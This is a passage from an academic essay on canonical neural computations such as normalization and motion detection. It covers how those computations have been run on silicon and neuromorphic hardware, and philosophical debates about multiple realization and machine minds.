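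Human-like performance also doesn't show how a network works internally. The network might subtract signals, as Ghosh and colleagues' network did, instead of detecting coincidences. To show that coincidence detection had emerged in a larger network, researchers would have to vary the delay between the ears, look for units with a preferred delay, and check that signals from one ear alone could not drive those units equally well.

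Another difficulty with supervised training is that nobody tells a young animal exactly where each sound comes from. *Learning spatial hearing via innate mechanisms* replaces the correct answers with feedback from a simple innate circuit, in which one ear excites a unit and the other inhibits it. This circuit can only detect roughly whether a sound is on the left or the right, but its feedback trains a larger network to locate sounds. This setup is closer to how an animal might learn, though it builds in a comparison between the ears from the start.

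### From a learned operation to a mental kind

When networks trained on a task develop an operation, that is evidence that the task favours it, and the evidence is stronger when the networks start with less in common. Lappalainen and colleagues' 50 networks were all built from one fly's wiring plan, so they are more like 50 descendants of one ancestor than 50 independent origins. Dhawan's convolutional networks are better evidence that training to estimate motion can produce fly-like responses, because they lacked fly-like wiring. Normalization has less support of this kind. In Eyono and colleagues' experiment, networks trained only to classify pictures did not develop normalized activity, even though it could have helped them handle changes in brightness. However, the test was strict and could have missed weaker gain control.

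Even a perfect match to T4 cells would not settle whether a network sees motion. Lappalainen and colleagues trained their networks only to estimate motion in film clips, and the networks had no body to steer. In a fly, the same signals help it hold a course, and in a person they help with recognising a moving object and deciding what to do about it. If direction-selective units were enough for seeing motion, a convolutional network with 8,161 adjustable parameters would see it too. A functionalist can avoid that conclusion by requiring the units to play the right part in a larger system, but then training has produced only one component of seeing motion.

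## Running these computations on digital hardware

The last premise of the argument about silicon is that digital hardware can implement the level at which minds arise. Implementing a circuit can mean building one of three things. A simulation calculates what the circuit would do, at any speed. A working substitute produces the same outputs as the circuit from the same inputs, fast enough to replace it in a body. A causal copy has parts that match the circuit's parts and affect one another in the same pattern, so disabling a part has the same effects as disabling its counterpart in the circuit.

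A laptop that needs an hour to calculate one second of a fly's motion vision is simulating it, but too slowly to steer a fly. A working substitute does not have to copy the causal steps of the original. For example, a two-point motion detector works on four numbers, which at 8 bits each have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. A memory chip that stored the answer for every combination would do the detector's job without multiplying or subtracting.

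### Motion detection and normalization in whole numbers

A digital chip can represent brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, which takes 8 bits. To run the Hassenstein-Reichardt detector, it could read two neighbouring light sensors 1,000 times a second and go through these steps each time:

1. Read the current values, *A* and *B*.
2. Fetch the values stored 50 readings ago, *A*′ and *B*′.
3. Multiply *A*′ by *B*, and *B*′ by *A*.
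4. Subtract *B*′*A* from *A*′*B*.
5. Store *A* and *B* for later.

If a spot with a brightness of 200 takes 50 milliseconds to travel from the left sensor to the right one, the output is 200 × 200 − 0 = 40,000. Movement the other way gives −40,000. The chip copies the causal structure of Hassenstein and Reichardt's diagram, but not that of a T4 cell, which multiplies by lifting inhibition.

For normalization, the chip squares each driving input, adds the squares to σ², and divides each square by the total. In the earlier example, with a 20% test, a 40% mask and a σ of 10%, the exact answer was 400/2,100 = 0.1905. If 255 stands for 100% contrast, the test becomes 51, the mask 102, and σ 25.5, which the chip might round to 26. It then computes 2,601/13,681 = 0.1901, which is stored in 8 bits as 48/255 = 0.1882. The squares and their sum are too big for 8 bits, so the chip needs more bits for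 the intermediate steps.

Neighbouring levels are 1/255 of full scale apart, so rounding to the nearest level changes a value by at most 1/510 of full scale, or about 0.2%. This error is proportionally larger for weak signals. For a pulse at 2% of full scale, it can reach about 10% of the pulse, and the product of two such pulses can be off by about 20%.

Rounding causes larger errors when a chip feeds each result into the next step. For example, a more realistic delay would move a stored value one fiftieth of the way towards the current reading each time. With 8 bits, a gap of 24 levels requires a step of 0.48 levels, which rounds to zero, so the stored value stays about 9% of full scale away from the reading. With 16 bits, the error is less than 0.04%.

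Taking readings at intervals causes a different error. If a striped pattern moves two thirds of a cycle between readings, the sensors register the same values as if it had moved one third of a cycle backwards, and the detector's output has the wrong sign. Taking readings more often prevents this.

Locating sounds needs much finer timing. At 48,000 samples a second, a common rate for digital audio, one sample lasts about 21 microseconds. The best neurons in the simulated chicken circuit resolved timing differences of about that size. A gerbil's natural range of timing differences extends 120 microseconds to either side of zero, and delays of whole samples would give only 11 values across it. Steps of 1 microsecond would require a million samples a second.

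Interpolation takes less computation. Averaging two neighbouring samples estimates the sound halfway between them, which delays it by half a sample. For a 500 Hz tone, which has 96 samples per cycle, the average is only 0.05% too small. At 8,000 Hz there are six samples per cycle and the average is 13% too small, so the chip would need a weighted sum of more samples. As long as the sampling rate is more than twice the highest frequency in the sound, the samples contain enough information to produce delays much shorter than the gap between them.

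### The silicon retina and the silicon owl

In the late 1980s, Carver Mead's group at the California Institute of Technology used silicon for analogue rather than digital computation. *A silicon model of early visual processing* (Mead and Mahowald, 1988) describes a chip with an array of 48 × 48 pixels. The chip represented signals directly as voltages and currents, without converting them into numbers.

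*Implementing Neural Architectures Using Analog VLSI Circuits* (Maher, DeWeerth and colleagues, 1989) explains how the silicon retina worked. Each pixel had a light sensor whose voltage rose with the logarithm of light intensity, over a more than ten-thousand-fold range of intensities. A network of resistors joined each pixel to its six neighbours and averaged their signals, as horizontal cells do in a vertebrate retina. An amplifier then subtracted this local average from the sensor's signal. Because the signals were logarithmic, the subtraction amounted to dividing intensities, so the output depended on contrast and very little on the overall light level.

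The group checked the chip against recordings from a bipolar cell. As the background became brighter, the chip's response curve shifted towards higher intensities, as the cell's did. The chip's output was also large at edges and close to zero in uniform areas.

The chip worked in real time, so it was a rough working substitute for one stage of a retina. It was also partly a causal copy, because neighbouring pixels physically changed each other's voltages. But Zaghloul and Boahen, who worked on a later silicon retina, point out that it covered only the cones, horizontal cells and bipolar cells. It had no counterpart to the starburst and ganglion cells that mammals use to detect the direction of motion.

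Maher and colleagues report that, to model hearing, the group combined an artificial cochlea with a model of the owl's circuit for comparing signals from the two ears. The group had also built delay lines from artificial neurons that passed pulses along, like the axons in Jeffress's array. These chips are good evidence that silicon can do some of what nervous tissue does, but weaker evidence that digital hardware can, because they used the physics of their transistors instead of arithmetic.

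### A fly's wiring diagram on digital chips

Most of the recent hardware work starts from one model of the fruit fly's brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built it from a connectome, a wiring diagram that records which neurons connect and through how many synapses. The model has 127,400 neurons, all with the same electrical properties. Each neuron has a voltage *v* and an input *g*, both in millivolts, and every tenth of a millisecond a computer updates them:

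*v* → *v* + (*g* − *v*)/200 and *g* → *g* − *g*/50

When *v* passes 7, the neuron fires, *v* and *g* return to zero, and the neuron ignores further input for 2.2 milliseconds. After 1.8 milliseconds, the impulse changes *g* in each target neuron by 0.275 for every synapse between the two neurons. *g* increases if the transmitter is excitatory and decreases if it is inhibitory. About 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

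Shiu and colleagues tested the model against living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause extension, and 10 did. Four of the 95 types predicted to have no effect also caused it. The model's output depended on the wiring. When simulated sugar-sensing neurons fired at 100 impulses per second, they always activated the motor neuron for the proboscis, but after the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, they did so in only one of 100 simulations.

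In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) moved this model onto neuromorphic chips, whose many small processors each have their own memory and exchange impulses as short messages. Intel's Loihi 2 is digital, unlike Mead's retina. The fly's brain took up 12 chips with a total of 1,440 processor cores, an average of about 96 neurons per core.

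Memory was the main obstacle, since some neurons receive more than 10,000 connections and each core has only 128 kilobytes for them. Wang and colleagues let connections share a memory entry if they had the same strength and target. This reduced the largest number of entries for any neuron from 10,356 to 165, but it works only if connections never change through learning. They also stored each strength in 9 bits, so they had to cap the strengths of the 1,091 strongest connections, about 0.007% of the total.

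Wang and colleagues repeated the sugar experiment ten times on the chips and in Brian 2, a standard simulation program for ordinary computers, and compared each neuron's average firing rate. The rates mostly agreed, but some neurons fired more on the chips and others less. They then added two of the chips' simplifications, the capped strengths and a different way of delivering the sugar signal, to a software version. It showed the same deviations, which is convincing evidence that those two simplifications caused them.

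In October 2026, *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) reported running a larger connectome, which includes the nerve cord, on a single FPGA, a chip whose logic circuits users can reconfigure. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, from the same month, reported simulating the nematode worm's nervous system on Loihi 2.

| Hardware | Neurons | Connections | Time to simulate one second |
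|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor running Brian 2 | About 140,000 | 15 million | 4.4 to 14 seconds |
| 12 Loihi 2 chips | About 140,000 | 15 million | 0.05 to 5.8 seconds |
| One FPGA | 166,700 | 25.6 million | 0.87 seconds on average |

The times for Loihi 2 vary so much because the chips do little work when few neurons fire. They ran the sugar experiment, in which about 0.3% of neurons were active, 19 times faster than real time. They fell behind real time when all the neurons fired at 10 impulses per second. The FPGA also fell slightly behind when the simulated fly saw a completely white image.

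Ye's chip had too little memory for the 41 bits that each neuron's state required, so Ye compressed each state to 24 bits. Over 20 seconds of simulated activity, only 42% of the impulses exactly matched those in the uncompressed version. A tiny rounding error can change when a neuron fires, and each changed impulse affects other neurons. Yet firing rates differed by less than a quarter of an impulse per second on average, and the network's total activity rose and fell almost identically. Since the impulses of real neurons also vary from one repetition to the next, matching firing rates is a reasonable standard for many purposes, though not for locating sounds, which depends on timing differences of microseconds.

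Ye also used the network to recognise handwritten digits, by training a simple readout of 554 neurons. The compressed version gave the same answer as the original for all 10,000 test images. A cruder way of fitting the state into 24 bits lost 63% of the impulses, and its activity bore little resemblance to the original's. That version still recognised slightly more digits correctly, 87.8% against 86.9%, so its accuracy did not reveal the distorted activity.

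Both systems simulate a simplified fly brain and can run in real time. Neither has worked as a substitute for a real one, since nobody has connected them to a fly's senses and muscles. Whether they are causal copies depends partly on what counts as a part. On the FPGA, 42 circuits take turns updating all 166,700 neurons, so the only hardware a neuron keeps is its place in memory. The stored values still depend on one another as the model's neurons do, and changing one value would alter the right ones later. But if each neuron must have its own active hardware, the FPGA does not qualify as a causal copy.

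### What the wiring diagram leaves out

Even a perfect copy of this model would lack some of the mechanisms behind the fly's canonical operations. Inhibition in the model only subtracts from a neuron's input, so it includes neither the presynaptic inhibition of the antennal lobe nor the shunting inhibition of T4 cells. Its neurons are also silent without input, so Mi9 would have no resting inhibition to lift. A network of neurons that only subtract can still perform division, but Shiu and colleagues tested feeding and grooming and did not look for division or motion sensitivity.

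A related test of smell gave unrealistic results. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same equations to 172,433 neurons of another fly without adjusting any constants. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the main cells of the mushroom body. In the model, each of two odours activated 68% of them, mostly the same cells.

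The fault came mostly from a self-sustaining loop of excitation in the antennal lobe. In the fly, much of the excitation in this loop passes through electrical synapses, which the model lacks. Reducing the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength brought the response close to the fly's. The software that identified transmitters had also labelled a pair of large inhibitory neurons as excitatory, but correcting this only lowered the figure to 42%.

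Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to a simulated body. The body reached 95% of 32 odour sources, compared with 18% when they shuffled the connections. This shows that the specific wiring mattered, but a hand-written rule set the direction of turns. The network set how strongly the body approached or avoided the smell, and its motor neurons adjusted the stride.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a similar project, in which Lappalainen and colleagues' network supplied the brain model with visual signals. The company called these signals "somewhat decorative" because they had little effect on what the virtual fly did. The project is the closest anyone has come to putting the fly's motion detectors into a simulated body with a whole brain.

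Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that a lifelike virtual animal can be misleading. They connected a simulated fly's body to the connectome of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs. A separate artificial network learned to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs, and the simulated fly walked much like a real one. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's connectome, because all the learning took place in the added network.

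The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga made the same criticism of Eon's fly in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the original brain model and now works at Eon, agreed that the fly was not a full copy. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined popular demonstrations in which a fly's connectome appears to play a video game. He found that most of those he could check also lacked a complete path from sensation to movement.

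### Does the medium matter?

Many philosophers think computation is medium independent, meaning that relations among variables define it, so any medium with enough degrees of freedom can carry it out. An artificial heart can be made of plastic but still has to move blood, whereas a motion detector that computes *A*′*B* − *B*′*A* doesn't have to use any particular physical quantity. Its variables can be voltages, concentrations or numbers in memory, as long as the medium has enough distinguishable states and those states affect one another in the right way.

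Piccinini and Bahar (2013), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, argue that neural computation is neither digital nor analogue and needs its own mathematical theory. Analogue computation uses signals that vary continuously, and digital computation uses strings of digits. A train of nerve impulses is not continuous, because it is made of separate events. It is not a string of digits either, because its effect depends on the rate or timing of the impulses, which can vary by degrees. A small delay can stop a coincidence detector in an owl's brain from firing, whereas a 1 in a computer that arrives slightly late within its time slot is still a 1.

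Piccinini's view of neural computation is compatible with medium independence, and does not imply that neural computation requires neurons. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, he writes that neural computations depend on features such as frequency and timing, which different physical systems can share. In *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation*, he treats digital and analogue computation as two species of a broader kind.

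Digital computers may still be able to simulate neural computation or replace a circuit in a body. A digital machine can approximate the rate and timing of impulses as closely as a task requires by using more bits and shorter time steps. The errors calculated above are limits of particular designs, and engineers can reduce them.

The view does challenge the idea that a digital machine performs the brain's own kind of computation whenever it calculates the brain's outputs. In the sugar experiment on Loihi 2, a neuron that fired 150 times per simulated second sent its messages nearly 3,000 times per real second, in fixed steps. The signals inside the chip therefore did not have the firing rate that the simulation represented. This makes no difference if a mind needs only the right relations among variables, but some theories of consciousness would require signals with the right timing in the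 physical world, which a fast simulation does not supply.

In *Brains as analog-model computers*, Shagrir argues instead that a system computes by mirroring mathematical relations among the things it represents, whether or not its signals are continuous. For example, the brainstem cells that convert eye-velocity signals into eye-position signals count as computing because their activity is related to their inputs as position is to velocity. A digital circuit that adds up velocity readings would preserve that relation too, so this account seems more favourable to digital implementation.

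Engineers also have reason to think the medium matters. Misha Mahowald, who designed the silicon retina with Mead, concluded in the thesis *VLSI Analogs of Neuronal Visual Processing* that the physical limits of a medium strongly affect the algorithm that develops in it. In *Neuromorphic electronic systems*, Mead attributed much of the brain's efficiency to its direct use of physical processes where a digital machine would calculate. Both claims concern which computations are efficient or likely to arise in a given medium, rather than which are possible. The shared memory entries on Loihi 2 are an example, since the hardware changed how the computation was organised but left the firing rates mostly the same.

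In 1989, Maher and colleagues described nerve impulses as "digital in amplitude and analog in time", which is close to Piccinini and Bahar's later description. Mead's group built a silicon circuit that produced such pulses without fixed time steps, at a rate that depended on its input current. Someone who believes that minds need such signals therefore has a reason to doubt that digital chips can support a mind, but not to doubt that silicon can.

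## Whether shared computations show multiple realization of mental kinds

A fly, a cat and a computer chip can all divide a signal by the activity of its neighbours, an operation called normalization. This counts as multiple realization only if all three are doing the same thing and their mechanisms differ in a way that matters. Philosophers disagree about how to judge sameness and difference, and about how much the mechanism explains. Most of the dispute is about operations such as normalization, which may not be mental.

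### What explains normalization

Kaplan argues in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* that a computational model explains something only to the extent that it describes the mechanism responsible. The model's variables should correspond to parts of the mechanism, and more accurate detail normally makes the explanation better. On this view, the normalization equation is a sketch of the mechanism, because its denominator represents the neighbouring neurons that weaken a cell's response but leaves out the synapses and transmitters involved.

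In 2014 the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta replied that research on normalization had not followed this path. Heeger's 1992 model left the mechanism vague, and two years later Carandini and Heeger suggested shunting inhibition. If shunting caused cross-orientation suppression, drugs that block GABA in the visual cortex should have abolished it, but they did not. By 2012 Carandini and Heeger had stopped looking for a single mechanism and called normalization a canonical computation. According to Chirimuuta, adding the details of each circuit would hide what the fly and the cat have in common.

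Chirimuuta explains the recurrence of normalization mainly by its role in efficient coding. Impulses use energy, so it is inefficient for neurons to signal the same information. Neighbouring points in a natural scene are usually similar, so neurons that each signal the light at one point repeat much of the same information. In simulations published in 2001, normalization made the responses of model visual and auditory neurons more independent. This kind of explanation also covers counterfactual cases, such as that a different pattern of suppression would be more efficient if natural scenes had different statistics.

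A second example is harder for Kaplan to accommodate. The weights of a simple cell in the visual cortex roughly follow a Gabor function, a wave that fades out on either side under a bell-shaped curve. None of the function's constants corresponds to a part of a neuron. But the function is an efficient way to signal both where a bar is and how wide it is, because its spread in position multiplied by its spread in frequency is 1/4π, the smallest value any filter can reach. If the cortex needed to signal only the bar's position, we would expect its cells to have different weights.

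Kaplan replied in *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* that such arguments misunderstand the scope of mechanistic explanation and the relevance of multiple realizability. If a fly's brain and a cat's brain perform division by different mechanisms, each can have its own mechanistic explanation, which need not cover the other. Wajnerman Paz (2017) takes a middle position, accepting that efficient coding adds a distinct kind of explanation but arguing that every explanation in this field is at least partly mechanistic, and that everything that has an explanation also has a purely mechanistic one.

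Research on normalization supports Kaplan on some questions and Chirimuuta on others. Only the mechanism explains why blocking GABA in a fly removes the effect of a public odour, because other mechanisms for division would have coded odours just as efficiently. The mechanism also explains where the equation should fail. For example, shunting divides the voltage of a silent cell but mostly subtracts from the firing rate of an active one.

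Neither fact explains why fly and cat brains both perform division. If the operation evolved twice because it was useful, Chirimuuta's explanation is the better one. But division may recur because synapses and inhibition produce it easily, in which case the mechanism would also explain the recurrence. Nobody has ruled this out, so it is too early to conclude that the mechanism explains little.

Chirimuuta's argument also gives less support to multiple realization than it appears to. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, point out that on this account a computational model redescribes the brain's behaviour in terms of the goals it achieves rather than the process that produces it. Two different kinds of process can bring the same benefit.

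### Four conditions

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro are among the main critics of the claim that mental kinds are multiply realized. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Multiple Realization Book* sets out the four conditions that they proposed in 2016. In simpler terms, two things multiply realize a kind if:

1. One scientific classification puts them in the same kind.
2. Another classification puts them in different kinds.
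3. The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that unite them in the first.
4. The difference between them goes beyond the ordinary variation among members of the kind.

Polger and Shapiro illustrate the conditions with corkscrews. A waiter's corkscrew has one hinged lever, and another common type has two. Both pull corks, and the levers are part of how they do it, so the two designs multiply realize the corkscrew. A red corkscrew and a blue one fail the third condition, because colour plays no part in pulling corks. A steel waiter's corkscrew and an aluminium one fail the fourth, because each design comes in both metals.

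These conditions rule out some well-known examples. In one, experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see. This does not show one capacity in two different kinds of tissue, because where the function was the same, the tissue was similar too. The rewired ferrets saw less well than normal ones, and their vision was closer to normal the more the rewired tissue had taken on the structure of visual cortex.

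Memory is harder to dismiss as an example of multiple realization, because sea slugs, mice and people all have it despite their very different nervous systems. Polger and Shapiro argue that "memory" covers several psychological capacities, each with its own physical basis. Splitting memory this way is reasonable when psychologists have independent evidence that the capacities differ. Without such evidence, anyone could use the same argument to dismiss any example of multiple realization.

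### Coarse and fine descriptions

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale raised a related objection in 1999. They argued that philosophers describe mental states coarsely but brains in fine detail, counting human pain and octopus pain as one state while listing every difference between the two brains. If philosophers used the same level of detail for both, a coarse description would make the brains look alike too, and a fine one would show differences between the pains.

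Normalization in the fly and the cat counts as multiple realization only if we describe the computation coarsely and the mechanism finely. If we describe both coarsely, the two animals share a computation, dividing by pooled activity, and a mechanism, in which activity in some neurons weakens the response of others. If we describe both finely, the mechanisms differ, but so do the computations, because their equations have different exponents and apply them at different steps.

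In *The functional unity of special science kinds*, Weiskopf argues that such a mismatch is often justified. His main example is lateral inhibition. The side branches that carry it in *Limulus* form an almost random tangle and use histamine as a transmitter, while the horizontal cells of mammals have highly specific connections and are joined into a sheet by electrical junctions. Silicon retinas have no transmitters, so a drug that blocks transmitter release would not affect them.

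The coarse and fine descriptions answer different questions. To explain why an eye exaggerates edges, it is enough to know that it has lateral inhibition of some kind. To explain the exact width and strength of the exaggeration, we need the particular form of inhibition and the circuit behind it. To find out how an unfamiliar eye does it, a physiologist may start from the general operation and list several circuits that could produce it, which means matching one coarse kind to many fine ones. (Weiskopf applies this to Mach bands, but acknowledges that lateral inhibition may not fully explain them.)

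Weiskopf also responds to a dilemma posed by Shapiro. Mechanisms that perform a function through different causal properties seem to have too little in common to form a scientific kind, but mechanisms that perform it through the same properties are not different realizations. Weiskopf answers that a functional category can be a kind because it is useful in many successful models, even if few general laws hold for all its members.

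Central pattern generators are circuits that produce rhythms for walking, swimming or digestion. In simulations of a three-neuron network that controls part of a lobster's digestion, 452,516 combinations of cells and connections produced an appropriate rhythm, even by fairly strict criteria. Biologists learn something about an animal's movements when they find a central pattern generator, whichever combination it uses.

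This seems a good reply to Bechtel and Mundale, as long as the coarse kind supports predictions of its own. A kind defined only by a response that fits the equation is too coarse, because it would include two chemicals competing for a receptor. It is more informative to define the kind as neurons that shift their response curves when other neurons become active, so that the animal can recognise a stimulus at different strengths. Researchers can test for this in a new species without knowing the circuit.

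### The conditions applied

Sound localization needs two rows in the table because coincidence detection is only one step in locating a sound from the interaural time difference.

| Proposed kind | Same kind? | Different mechanisms? | Does the difference affect how it works? | Beyond ordinary variation? | Multiple realization? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive normalization (fly and cat) | Yes, if exponents and pools may vary | Yes, though the cat's is unsettled | Yes | Probably | Probable |
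| Detecting the direction of motion (fly and mouse) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the broad kind |
| Coincidence detection (owl and gerbil) | Yes | Only in part | In part | Not clearly | Weak case |
| Locating sound by timing (owl and gerbil) | Yes, as a task | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Undecided |

Normalization meets the first condition because the fly and the cat share a specific effect, in which a second stimulus shifts the response curve without lowering its maximum. Their mechanisms also seem to differ in a relevant way, since blocking GABA abolishes the suppression in the fly but not in the visual cortex. Flies' glomeruli vary in where GABA acts, but that is a smaller difference than whether the suppression depends on GABA at all. The verdict is only "probable" because the cat's mechanism is still uncertain. If synaptic depression causes much of the suppression in the cortex, the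 two mechanisms will be more alike, since the fly's synapses also depress.

Motion detection is the best of these cases because physiologists have traced the fly and mouse circuits in detail. The delay arises in the input neurons in the fly but probably inside the dendrite in the mouse. Because the delay is essential for telling one direction from the other, the third condition is met. Within a single fly, T4 and T5 cells both rely on input neurons for the delay and differ mainly in how they amplify the preferred direction. Their differences therefore give little support to the objection that mechanisms of motion detection may vary a lot even within one animal.

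This verdict depends on defining the kind broadly, as a circuit that responds selectively to direction by comparing earlier and later signals. If the kind were defined as a three-arm detector that multiplies on one side and divides on the other, the mouse's circuit might not belong to it.

Coincidence detection is a weaker case, because the cells of birds and mammals share many features, including fast potassium channels. Carr and Soares (2002) suggest that such shared features may have evolved independently in response to the same pressures. But convergence does not guarantee multiple realization, because separate lineages can evolve the same mechanism.

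Owls and gerbils differ more in how their neurons represent the direction of a sound. But cats and macaques appear to use several arrangements at different frequencies, so this difference may be ordinary variation.

*Bird Brains* (2017) considers a later stage of hearing, which takes place in clusters of cells in birds and in the neocortex in mammals. It accepts only provisionally that the psychological capacities are the same, because birds and mammals live so differently. A similar doubt applies to the other rows. A fly and a mouse can both detect the direction of motion without sharing the capacity to see motion, so the verdicts about operations do not automatically extend to mental kinds.

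### From several circuits to any medium

Motion detection is good evidence that a computation is not tied to one kind of circuit, and normalization probably is too. This conclusion is easy to confuse with the stronger one that any medium with enough distinguishable states will do.

Neither case supports the strong conclusion, because every animal in the comparison uses neurons. Flies and mice have different circuits, but both build them from cells with electrically charged membranes, ion channels and chemical synapses. The comparison therefore shows that the circuit design can vary, but not that a system made of other materials could do the same job.

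The absence of other materials is not evidence against the strong conclusion either. Arthropods, vertebrates and molluscs descend from ancestors that already had nerve cells, so evolution modified those cells, and silicon was never an available alternative. Biology can show how much circuits vary within one family of materials. The argument needs three additions to extend beyond that family.

The first is a reason to think that only the pattern of the material's states matters to the operation. Gualtiero Piccinini answers that computation is medium independent by definition. Polger and Shapiro object that this confuses two senses of "abstract". A number is abstract because it has no physical properties, while a description is abstract if it leaves out detail. Leaving out detail does not change the thing described, so calling water "the stuff that fills the oceans" does not make it multiply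 realizable.

They also find a problem in the definition of "medium independent". If the term means "multiply realizable in its inputs and outputs", then multiple realizability is assumed when it should be proved. If it means only that some physical properties matter and others do not, it is true of almost any causal process. For example, a ball's acceleration down a slope does not depend on its colour.

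This is a good objection against anyone who argues from the definition alone. It matters less for simple operations, because engineers have supplied the second addition, a working example in another material. The silicon retina subtracts a local average without any cells. Weiskopf also describes an experiment in which researchers replaced one neuron in a lobster's digestive network with an electronic one, and the network could still produce the same overall rhythm. These two examples do not show that any material would work, but silicon is the material that matters for the argument about machines.

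The third addition is the hardest to supply. It requires the functions that make up a mind to be as easy to transfer as these operations, and Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that they may not be.

### How function limits material

Cao starts from the functionalist idea that a part's role makes it the kind of part it is. But a role restricts what can fill it, and a more detailed role leaves fewer candidates. A corkscrew can be made of many materials because its job is simple. Brain cells do many jobs at once, because evolution never separated information processing from keeping cells alive.

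In a familiar thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. This seems possible in principle if impulses are the only inputs and outputs, but neurons also respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through tissue and can carry signals from blood vessels. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also acts as a signal between neurons. Other cells called astrocytes help regulate synapses, and experiments have shown that they directly control some behaviour in fruit flies. Neurons also change their own future responses as they learn.

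A replacement would need to detect and release the same chemicals, change itself in the same ways and do all of this quickly enough. A computer could try to calculate the chemistry instead, but Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. So a simulation that is possible in theory may be impossible in the time and space a brain has.

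Cao does not deny that a system with exactly the same functional organization as a brain would have the same mental states, but argues that perhaps only something very like a brain could have that organization. Cao's doubts concern the whole collection of functions in a normal mind. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow capacities under restricted conditions, since far fewer properties matter. Canonical computations are narrow capacities of this kind. Success with a silicon retina is therefore compatible with Cao's argument, and is little evidence about whether the rest of the brain would transfer as easily.

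Cao's argument also has a problem with grain. Two people's brains differ in countless chemical details, and one person's brain changes from day to day. If every detail counted, no two people could share a mental state. Cao therefore needs a reason to include nitric oxide or astrocytes in the function of, say, pain, while leaving out other differences between people. For some states that reason may exist. Researchers could look for it by changing nitric oxide signaling or astrocyte activity while keeping the pattern of impulses the same, and testing whether the mental capacity changes. This would be extremely difficult, because these processes normally affect the impulses too.

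Rejecting multiple realization does not rule out silicon minds. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Polger and Shapiro think it begs the question to assume that a machine psychologically like us would differ from our brains in a relevant way. If the machine and the brain belonged to the same sufficiently broad physical kind, an identity theorist could accept that both had minds. The reviewer objects that a kind broad enough to include neurons and electronic circuits looks more like a functional kind. Either way, whether a machine could have a mind depends on which properties a mind requires, and calling the case "multiple realization" does not settle that.

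### Computation as a simplification

In 2014 Chirimuuta described normalization as multiply realized, but later became more doubtful about computation itself. Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta’s The Brain Abstracted*, summarizes the later view that the brain is too complicated for any model to describe directly. Neuroscientists have to simplify, and treating the brain as a computer is useful because it lets them pick out the processes that seem to handle information and set the rest aside as background support. On this view, it is a mistake to infer from a model's success that the brain really is a computer.

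That would undermine an early step in the argument about silicon. If the fly and the cat only resemble the same mathematical model, they may have no computation in common that a chip could share.

Sprevak, in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, accepts that computational models simplify but denies that this makes them mere analogies. A pocket calculator clearly computes, even though the addition function covers every pair of numbers and the calculator can handle only those that fit on its display. Similarly, a programmer may describe a computer as running a simple series of steps, although other software has reordered those steps, replaced some with stored answers and added new ones to suit the chip. In both cases the machine computes even though the description is idealized.

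Chirimuuta replies that engineers build calculators to match a mathematical description and design digital computers so that programmers can mostly ignore the hardware, whereas evolution had no reason to keep function and material separate in brains. A weather simulation can predict a storm without being one, and Chirimuuta finds it implausible that brains should be the exception among natural objects. The argument is about digital computers, and Chirimuuta allows that analogue machines, in which function and material are more closely linked, may resemble brains more.

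Sprevak suggests that natural selection could replace the engineer by favouring brains that solve the computational problems an animal faces. This is plausible for the fly's motion detectors, since flies steered worse when Groschner and colleagues removed a receptor involved in multiplication. The equation simplifies what a T4 cell does, but it describes a step that matters to the animal. Burnston adds that Chirimuuta's more definite claims, such as that a brain could not be a computer, are hard to reconcile with the view that every description of the brain is a partial perspective.

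Sprevak therefore seems right that idealization is not evidence against computation in the brain. But Chirimuuta's warning still applies when we move from a model to a machine, because a successful model of one operation may leave out something that another operation depends on. For example, simplified neurons had correctly predicted much of the fly's feeding behaviour, but they gave unrealistic responses to odours in Minnick and colleagues' simulation, which lacked electrical synapses.

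## From single operations to conscious states

Normalization and motion detection happen in circuits, while pain and seeing belong to whole creatures. In 1969 the philosopher Daniel Dennett made this distinction by separating the personal level of explanation, which deals with people, their sensations and what they do, from the sub-personal level, which deals with brains and events in the nervous system. Drayson explains in *The personal/subpersonal distinction* that Dennett wanted to defend psychologists who were breaking a person's abilities into simpler ones. To explain how someone judges depth, for example, they proposed subsystems that discriminate between inputs or evaluate information.

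Critics said that this approach described the parts with words that apply only to the whole, like calling hydrogen atoms wet because water is wet. They also said that it explained an intelligent person by intelligent parts, which would themselves need explaining. Dennett replied that a part can resemble the whole closely enough for the same word to fit. And the regress ends if each team of parts is less intelligent than what it explains, until the parts are simple enough to describe without mental terms.

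The canonical operations belong at or near that bottom level. Drayson's examples of sub-personal processes include the early stages of vision that Marr studied. People have no beliefs about the equations that turn light intensities into edges, and they cannot reason from the intermediate results. Dividing one neuron's firing rate by the activity of many others is even simpler, and a physiologist can describe it completely without saying that anything "discriminates" or "evaluates".

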